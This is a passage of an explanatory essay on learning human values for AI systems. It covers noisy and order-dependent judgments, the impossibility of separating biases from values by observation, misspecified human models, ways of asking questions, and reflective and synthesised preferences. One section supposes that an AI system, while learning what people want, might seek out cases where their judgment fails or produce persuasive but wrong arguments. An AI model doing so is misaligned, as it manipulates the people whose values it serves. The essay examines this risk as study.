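A plausible reason for the difference is that a learner can overcome fixed-size noise in the answer by asking about two patients who differ greatly. When the weights vary, making the patients twice as different doubles both the real gap and the noise, so more extreme cases are no easier to interpret. But part of the difference may come from the settings. With features that run from 1 to 10, noise in the weights disturbs a typical random pair about four times as much as noise in the answer does at the same nominal level, so the comparison may exaggerate how much the kind of noise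 matters.

All of these people were simulated, and Keswani and colleagues called for studies in which real participants answer both chosen and random questions. Their larger kidney study, which followed, doesn't make this comparison because they drew its cases at random, apart from the repeated pairs and attention checks. It confirms that some people's rules appear to shift between sessions, as in the simulations, but it doesn't show that active learning would have done worse as a result.

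In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of choosing questions, using other AI models as judges instead of human respondents. They trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters on the judges' preferences between pairs of responses. Their active method chose prompts on which the trained model's responses were most uncertain, then picked the pairs of responses that the model already rated most differently. It gave little or no consistent advantage over random choice in how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help one model, Gemma-2B, whose scores on general benchmarks sometimes collapsed with random selection but stayed steady with active selection.

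Oh and colleagues suspect that random samples are informative enough for models that have already learned so much. This explanation doesn't involve people changing their answers, so their result doesn't confirm the simulations. Their method also avoided close calls when it picked the final pairs, so it is a poor test of learning from edge cases. *ActiveDPO* (2025) predicts that different active methods will perform about equally well on very noisy data, which fits the simulations with varying weights.

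### Why behaviour can't separate a bias from a value

The learner in the worked example could have recovered if it had known how strongly the wording affected the person's answers. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the learner can't work this out through observation alone, however long it observes the person.

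They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. What an observer sees is the behaviour π, where

π = p(R)

Many combinations of p and R produce the same π. For any pair that fits, the opposite pair, in which the person wants the reverse of R and always plans against their own wishes, fits equally well because the two reversals cancel out. Another pair that fits is one in which the person wants nothing and simply behaves as they do.

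Consider someone who approves of diverting the trolley when Switch comes first and disapproves when it follows Footbridge. Each of these descriptions fits:

| What the person values | How their judgment goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Saving the most lives | Footbridge makes them think too much about the killing |
| Not killing anyone | Switch on its own makes them overlook the killing |
| Different things in different orders | It doesn't |
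| Losing the most lives | They choose against their own values, except after Footbridge |

More data of the same kind can't show which of the four descriptions is right, because all four would still fit even if a learner knew exactly what this person would say in every order and wording.

Scientists normally deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. The opposite pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. The degenerate pairs, such as the person who wants nothing, are among the simplest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally, without a proof, that a description people would recognise as reasonable probably takes more information, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and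 when it applies. For the anchoring experiment with social security numbers, for example, one would have to explain why the effect was larger for some products than for others. All the results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

No one would seriously consider the last row of the table, and that supports their conclusion. People rule it out using assumptions they bring to the data, such as that others usually want what they pursue. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough. But common sense helps less with the first two rows, which correspond to a real dispute among philosophers. Asking the person which answer was the mistake may help, though the reply would be more behaviour that could depend on how and when someone asked.

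### How wrong the model of the person can be

Developers have to assume something about how people's answers relate to their values, and they will never get it exactly right. They usually assume that people are noisily rational, which means people choose better options more often and make random mistakes. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that making this assumption about people with other biases harmed inferences about what they value much more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes the person can see both will conclude that the small reward must be worth nearly as much as the larger one. A learner that knows the person is short-sighted can avoid this mistake.

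*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred goal. For any set of observed actions from a continuous range, and any assumed model, there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true goal is very far from the one the learner infers. The proof constructs this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the exact actions that appear in the data, which is a very contrived kind of bias.

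Their other main result is more encouraging. It requires the probability of each action to depend on the goal in a smooth, single-peaked way. For example, if making chocolate more rewarding has already led someone to prefer it to vanilla, making it more rewarding still must not send them back to vanilla. Then

expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average gap between the real person's behaviour and the assumed model, and c is larger when the probabilities single out the goal more sharply. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the error in the goal.

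Hong and colleagues checked this in simple grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game. The game's ten human players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the researchers made their model of the players more accurate, their estimate of where the players were trying to land improved steadily, with no sudden failures.

This is good evidence for learning goals from skilled behaviour with a clear purpose, but weaker evidence for learning them from answers to trolley problems. The proof assumes that the data would identify a single true goal if the model of the person were right. That assumption is reasonable for the position of a landing pad, but doubtful when someone constructs an answer on the spot.

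D is also an average over the situations the person ordinarily gets into. In the worked example, where the learner expected 20% yeses and got 60%, the gap for that question is about 0.38 by the paper's measure. If only one question in a hundred is like this and the model is right about the rest, the average is about 0.004. For a learner that seeks out such questions, the gap would be the full 0.38. The theorem doesn't cover questions the learner chooses, but it suggests that a model of people can be accurate enough for everyday behaviour and still too inaccurate for edge cases.

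### Human judgment outside the conditions that shaped it

So far we have assumed that the person has a rule and that the difficulty is inferring it from their answers. In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, argued that the rule itself might fail in unfamiliar cases. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, a problem called distributional shift. They also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often very slightly, to cause a failure. Dai saw no reason to expect human judgment to be free of these faults, since evolution and experience also shaped it under a limited range of conditions. People's values might make sense only in a small region of possible situations and produce essentially random answers outside it.

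Dai asked readers to imagine a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it acceptable to shut the game down? Does it matter whether the player saves it first, never intends to resume it, or knows that identical creatures are living in another copy? Leaving the game running forever isn't a safe default, because it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere. Dai doubted that anyone's gut feelings were a reliable guide to such questions.

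The argument applies even to an AI system that is trying to help. Such a system might give people new powers and choices faster than their moral thinking could develop. While trying to learn what people most want, it might in effect search for situations where their judgment fails, or produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Some readers replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange, and that human reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which it evolved. Dai accepted that gut feelings and careful reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and he thought the check might fail against something searching hard for its weaknesses. Another reader asked how people's values could be mistaken if those values are the standard an AI system is supposed to meet. Dai answered that it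 doesn't seem right to treat random behaviour as someone's real values and try to maximise it.

The experiments don't support the strongest version of Dai's claim. If judgments became random as soon as a case was far-fetched, people would not have repeated most of their verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas after a week, and the order effect on the temperature case should have been easy to replicate. But philosophers wrote those cases to be understood, and nobody had searched through millions of descriptions for the ones that people misjudge most badly. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well people would judge cases found by such a search. Stable judgments don't fully refute Dai either, since a person can make the same mistake every time.

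### Whether rare mistakes matter

A few wrong answers about edge cases may do little harm. The candidate rules agree about ordinary cases by definition, so a system that has learned the wrong rule will still handle those cases correctly. If one decision in 10,000 involves an edge case, and the system has learned the wrong verdict on a fifth of them, it will make one mistake in 50,000 decisions, which is a lower error rate than that of many human institutions.

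This reply is convincing for a system that only judges the cases people bring to it, provided that no single mistake is catastrophic. It is much weaker for a system that searches for the option with the highest score. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is a bad one that the wrong rule rates above all the others, like the dolls in Soares's example. A system that judges one random plan will meet such a plan 0.1% of the time. A system that compares 1,000 random plans and carries out the best-scoring one will choose a bad plan whenever at least one is among them, and the chance of that is

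1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

How often the system meets an edge case depends on how many options it can search, as well as on the world. The more it can search, the less reassuring it is that the cases it has learned wrongly are rare.

Rare cases can also become common as the world changes. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that distributional shift is inevitable for systems that operate in general settings, and that no reward function fixed in advance can remove the resulting uncertainty. He proposes research on how a system can detect unfamiliar situations so that it can act cautiously in them. Caution would reduce the number of edge cases in which the system relies on a doubtful verdict. But if being cautious means stopping to ask a person, the system will again rely on a doubtful verdict, this time to make a real decision.

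## Steadier ways of asking, and which answer should count

The way the system asks for a person's verdict partly determines how doubtful that verdict is. In *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) compared measuring a constructed preference to architecture rather than archaeology, because the questioner helps to build the person's values instead of digging up existing ones. They proposed a "building code" for questions about preferences, to rule out known faults as real building codes do.

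A remedy can make answers steadier without making them better. A bathroom scale with its pointer glued at 70 kilos gives the same reading every time. Similarly, a researcher who always words a question the same way may get steady answers, even though another wording would have produced different but equally steady ones.

In *Improving Preference Assessment* (2006), Carlson and Bond use a stricter test, judging one method better than another if its results stay the same when the irrelevant context changes. The glued scale passes this test too, so it helps to compare the answers with something outside the questionnaire. Carlson and Bond describe a 1980 study in which Wright and Kriewall surveyed high-school students and predicted where they would apply to college a year later. The predictions were better for students who had first received a list of college features, thought about what they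 wanted and made a practice choice. Verdicts on trolley problems are harder to check because there is no later decision, like a college application, to compare them with.

### Asking again and asking differently

The simplest remedy is to repeat a question and give more weight to the answers that people repeat. Suppose that two rules predict opposite answers, and that a person gives their usual answer with probability p. One answer should then multiply the odds in favour of the rule that predicts it by

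p / (1 − p)

Response stability was about 99% for the easy kidney pairs, or about 99 stable responses for every unstable one. For a hard pair with a stability of 86%, the ratio is about 6 to 1. A learner that counts both answers equally will give too much weight to the hard one or too little to the easy one.

Estimating p from a few repetitions can make random answers look stable. Someone who answers a question ten times by tossing a coin will look 62% stable on average, and the learner would then multiply the odds by about 1.6 for an answer that carries no information. We don't yet know whether such weighting improves a reward model.

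Another remedy is to vary the question on purpose. Carlson and Bond cite advice from other researchers to collect answers on several different scales and to describe the same problem in several ways. Opposite influences may then partly cancel out, but varying the question can also reveal why someone's answers differ. Here are two invented people who answer the same question 20 times:

| | "Yes" when the question mentions lives saved | "Yes" when it mentions deaths | "Yes" overall |
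|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 10 out of 10 | 0 out of 10 | 50% |
| Hana | 5 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 | 50% |

A learner that looks only at the average will conclude that both are undecided. Hana may well be, but Gus always gives the same answer to the same wording. He might be able to settle the matter if someone showed him both wordings and asked which of his answers he stands by. If the learner had used only one wording, it would have treated Gus as one of its most reliable respondents.

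### Options side by side

Comparing options can help people judge a feature that means little on its own, such as the number of jobs a politician would bring. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) gives another example, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses. People favour a new-looking dictionary over a torn one until they see the two together and notice that the torn one has twice as many entries.

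The better answer is harder to identify in an example from Barak-Corren and Bazerman. One job pays you $75,000 and pays similar candidates the same. Another pays you $85,000 and pays them $95,000. People rate the first job more highly when they consider each offer alone, but prefer the second when they see both. The second job pays more, but anyone who takes it will go to work every day knowing that their colleagues earn more.

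Sunstein (2023), in *Deciding Inconsistently*, concludes that neither way of asking is reliable. People overlook features that are hard to assess alone when they judge options separately, but when they compare options, they may give too much weight to a difference that would hardly affect them afterwards. For example, a shopper might pay extra for a slightly sharper television and never notice the sharpness at home. A seller can exploit either weakness. Sunstein thinks the best method depends on the purpose of the decision, and that considering the whole range of options would sometimes be much better but is often impractical.

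Comparing moral cases may make each person more consistent but also make people disagree more with each other. Most people who saw the two boxcar emergencies together chose either to drop the man or to do nothing, and these choices follow from opposing principles that are both easy to state. A learner that relies on comparisons could therefore favour easily stated values, even if people express other values, held just as strongly, when they judge the cases separately.

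### Breaking a judgment into parts

People who have already decided what they think of an option's features may be harder to influence when they see the whole option. Carlson and Bond tested this with 68 students, who chose between a more comfortable backpack and a cheaper one. Pictures in the corners of the page showed either clouds, to suggest comfort, or dollar bills. Some students had first read a list of features that backpacks can have, such as different materials and padding thicknesses, without learning which backpack had which.

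Among students who hadn't seen the list, 46.7% chose the cheaper backpack when the page showed dollar bills, compared with 11.1% when it showed clouds. Among students who had seen it, the dollar bills didn't make the cheaper backpack more popular. Carlson and Bond also found that the list reduced the effects of framing and of adding an inferior option, and that people could get similar results by writing their own lists.

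The backpack percentages are very rough because each group had only about 17 students. The list may also have influenced the students by making comfort seem more important, since it explained that thick padding stops the contents from jabbing the wearer. Canceling the effect of the pictures would have left the students halfway between the two extremes, but only 7.1% of those who had read the list chose the cheaper backpack when the page showed dollar bills.

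*Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* reports a trial inspired by the building code of Payne and colleagues. Participants learned methods for making trade-offs, practised them on a familiar decision, and then applied them to a problem concerning oyster habitats. Their weights appeared free of the prominence effect, the tendency to overweight whichever feature seems most important. This is encouraging, but the trial had only two participants, both habitat managers.

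Moral judgments may be harder to split into separately weighted features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a donated kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that don't just add up the features. One participant thought it mattered whether a patient had children, but not whether they had one child or two, because one child losing a parent was already an enormous harm. Others said children mattered only if they were young. Adding separate weights for each feature would misrepresent these views, even if the weights were steady.

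Most participants liked the idea of giving each feature a weight, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. If the interviewers had insisted on exact numbers, the participants would probably have had to invent them.

### Practice and explanation

Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments with noises and microwaves suggested that practice makes choices more consistent. In another experiment, they had 182 students consider pairs of products, such as running shoes or bicycles. Half chose between the two products, and the others only read about them. All then rated how important each feature was and gave a range around each rating to show how certain they were. Those who had made a choice gave slightly narrower ranges, though the difference was borderline.

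Narrower ranges are evidence that choosing makes people feel surer, but not that it makes them more consistent. The students were also estimating what would matter to an average student, so they may have become surer about other people's preferences rather than their own.

Asking people for reasons can also change their answers. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, but didn't affect their sensitivity to consequences or their general preference for acting or not acting. Some earlier theories had linked careful thought to a greater concern for consequences. The change is an improvement only if the norms deserve the extra weight, so the learner can't assume that reflection only removes noise. Reflection also doesn't reliably remove order effects,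 which persisted among philosophers who had to stop and think.

The kidney interviews give a closer look at people changing their minds. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked participants to imagine being on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first said which features of a patient should count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the earlier kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, where people's answers to them had been unstable.

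Four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. Two of them reconsidered the importance of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Another had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but while comparing two patients began to treat the hours as a sign of how good each patient's life would be.

Six participants were unsure of some of their judgments, and several wanted to know more about the patients. Missing information can also make judgments unstable. A participant who imagines a patient's dependent as a toddler in one session and a teenager in the next may choose differently, even if their values haven't changed. A researcher could prevent this by stating the dependent's age, but not by repeating the question.

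The participant who reconsidered working hours gave an understandable reason, which they had thought of while looking at a concrete case. This is better evidence of learning than a reversal without a reason. However, the interviewers didn't ask again a week later, and the choice-blindness experiment showed that people can argue fluently for a position they never chose. In a discussion, the other person also influences which considerations come up.

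### Training people to fit the learner's model

Designers usually try to make a learner's model fit the way people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people answer so that their answers would fit the model. Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The participants then compared short sections of different routes.

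A person can judge such a section by the points collected in it or by how good the driver's decisions were. The second method uses regret, the gap between the best final score available at the start of the section and the best still available at its end. Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal, so it can finish with 50 − 6 = 44 points. In one section, it detours to collect a coin and ends seven moves from the goal. In another, it heads straight for the goal and ends three moves away.

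| Three-move section | Points in the section | Best possible final score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour for a coin | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 + 43 = 41 | 3 |
| Straight towards the goal | −3 | −3 + 47 = 44 | 0 |

Someone who counts points will prefer the detour, while someone who judges decisions will prefer the direct route, even though both want the vehicle to reach the goal. If the learner assumes the wrong method of judging, it may overestimate how much one of them values coins.

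Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one method or the other. They showed some participants the points or the regret for each section, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group. They asked this group which path had better immediate outcomes or which reflected better decision-making, instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

| Intervention | People per group | Effect on answers |
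|---|---|---|
| Showing the figures | 39 to 43 | Clear shift towards either method |
| Training, same game | 10 | Clear shift towards either method |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Clear shift towards points, none towards regret |
| New question | 9 | Small shift, significant only towards points |

The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired people out. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question intended to favour a third method made people's answers fit regret significantly better. So even a carefully designed question can influence people in a way its designers didn't intend.

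Because the researchers had taught everyone the scoring rules, they could check whether a learner recovered the right goal from the answers. In most cases, it did so more often after the interventions. The exception was the group trained to count points in the original game. Their answers fitted the points model better, but the learner did comparatively poorly with them. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a goal from point totals. Training people to conform to a model can therefore succeed without improving what the learner infers.

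The scoring rules also make it reasonable to describe this as measurement. Everyone knew what the vehicle was supposed to achieve, and the training only specified how to express that knowledge. A trolley problem has no agreed scoring rules. Asking which choice has the better outcome draws attention to the number of deaths, while asking which is the better decision leaves more room for a rule against killing. If someone hasn't decided how much each consideration matters, the wording of the question may determine their answer.

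One could test for this by training two groups to answer in different ways, then inferring each group's values using the model it had learned. If the training changed only how people expressed their values, the two sets of inferred values should agree. If they differed, the training probably supplied some of the values that the learner was supposed to discover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting answers under several models, for a different reason. Answers under one model can show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and answers under another can show that buying the ticket was a bad decision. These judgments don't conflict, so a learner should keep both instead of averaging them.

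People can also influence the result deliberately. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which annotators who believed their answers would train an AI system overrode their own judgments to teach it a certain norm. Such answers might accurately record what people want the system to do, but not what they would do themselves.

### Keeping the first answer

Even with better questions, a system that learns from people's judgments will get conflicting answers. The participant who changed their mind about working hours gave two different answers, and the system has to decide which one should count.

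One policy is to keep the first answer, so that the questioner can't steer the person with further questions. A system that kept asking until it got a "considered" view could choose questions that led to whichever view was easiest to satisfy. Keeping the first answer may also be the best policy for some purposes. Payne and colleagues say that a building code for measuring preferences should depend on whether the aim is design or prediction, and someone's quick reaction may predict what they will buy in a shop better than an hour of reflection would.

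But a person's first answer is also influenced by whoever chose what they would read first. Keeping that answer would also mean overruling the participant in the kidney study, who no longer agreed with their first answer after noticing a reason to count working hours.

### The answer after reflection

Most philosophers would give the participant's later view more authority. In 1971, John Rawls described reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares their verdicts on cases with their general principles and revises whichever seems less secure until the two fit. This lets people correct mistakes by their own standards. Rawls also advised starting from considered judgments and leaving out those made with hesitation or little confidence. This advice is hard to follow in active learning, which tends to select the cases people hesitate over.

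In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI system should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act on those wishes where they converged and hold back where they still conflicted. He gave the example of someone who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows where it is should hand over box B.

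The diamond case is easy because the person's goal is fixed and only a fact is missing. Moral reflection can have several end points. Suppose that someone believes it is acceptable to divert the trolley, that it is wrong to push the man, and that there is no morally important difference between the two acts. These beliefs are inconsistent, so one has to go:

| Belief she gives up | View she ends up with |
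|---|---|
| Diverting is acceptable | Both acts are wrong |
| Pushing is wrong | Both acts are acceptable |
| The acts don't differ in an important way | Diverting is acceptable and pushing is wrong |

Each of the three views is consistent, and she might hold any of them for the rest of her life. The one she reaches could depend on which argument she hears first. A system that simulates her reflection has to choose an order for the arguments, so order effects could return at a stage where nobody can observe them. Yudkowsky's rule about convergence helps only if the system tries enough different orders to detect that they lead to different views.

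### A synthesis of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone wants. In 2019 Armstrong proposed a different approach, which Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces as a way to leave most of the work of inferring preferences to the AI, while humans build in the right assumptions. Armstrong looks for partial preferences in people's mental models. A partial preference compares two situations that differ in one respect, as when someone wishes they were rich rather than poor.

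The system would find these preferences through brief hypothetical questions that avoid unusual states of mind and long chains of reasoning, because Armstrong accepts that asking can create a preference. It would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations, weight them by strength and add them up. Preferences about one's own preferences, such as a wish to be less biased, would raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Answers about extreme situations would count for less, because familiar concepts may no longer apply there. For instance, if a plant were conscious, it might no longer be a plant in the usual sense.

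This method doesn't have to treat one answer as genuine and discard the others. It can also draw on general preferences to prevent disasters. If a system concluded that it should end all human relationships because they sometimes cause pain, people's strong preference against total loneliness would count heavily against the plan.

The rules of the synthesis can settle a close case, though. Suppose someone's everyday preferences weigh 6 in favour of diverting the trolley, and their answers about far-fetched killings weigh 8 against it. The total is 6 − 8 = −2, so the system should not divert the trolley. If the designers count far-fetched answers at half strength, the total is 6 − 4 = +2, so it should divert the trolley. If the person has no opinion about the right discount, the designers have made the moral decision.

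Armstrong hopes that many reasonable versions of the rules would produce acceptable results, even if they differed in detail. One reader of his proposal doubted that the step of extending preferences to new situations could work at all. Someone may value positive conscious experience without knowing how to tell whether a strange physical system has any, and it isn't clear that any amount of data about their ordinary preferences would tell them.

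### Leaving the matter open

A person's existing values may not settle some cases. That would explain why their answers conflict, and a better method of asking would then create an answer instead of finding one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment (2024)* argues that preferences fail to capture the full meaning of human values, and that utility functions, which give every outcome a number, neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale.

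Philosophers support this possibility with what they call the small-improvement argument. Suppose that someone can't decide between a career as a lawyer and one as a musician. If the two careers had exactly the same value for her, then

u(law) = u(music)

and even a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. Yet she may find that an extra $100 a year doesn't help her decide. In that case the careers were not equally good, and neither was better. No single number for each career can represent her view.

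An experimenter would have trouble telling this apart from a noisy tie. In the standard model of noisy choice, a small improvement might raise her chance of choosing law from 50% to 55%, and the experimenter would need nearly 800 answers to detect the change reliably. A large improvement is a better test, because if she would still be torn after a rise she considers substantial, a near tie is a much less plausible explanation.

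A system that accepted this view would need a way to record that a person has no settled answer. The KWIK learner has the symbol ⊥ for cases it can't decide, but its mathematical model has no equivalent for the person. With such an option, the system could avoid treating a forced verdict as evidence for one rule or the other. It could favour plans that are acceptable under both rules, and leave people free to decide later.

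Some decisions can't wait, so the matter can't always be left open. A donated kidney will spoil if nobody chooses a patient, and a system that does nothing still affects who lives. Leaving a matter open also risks giving up too early, since the right question might have brought out a view that earlier questions missed. When a decision is urgent, people may at least agree on a procedure. Someone who can't say which of two patients has the stronger claim may have a settled view about whether a hospital should use a waiting list, a vote or a lottery to choose between them.
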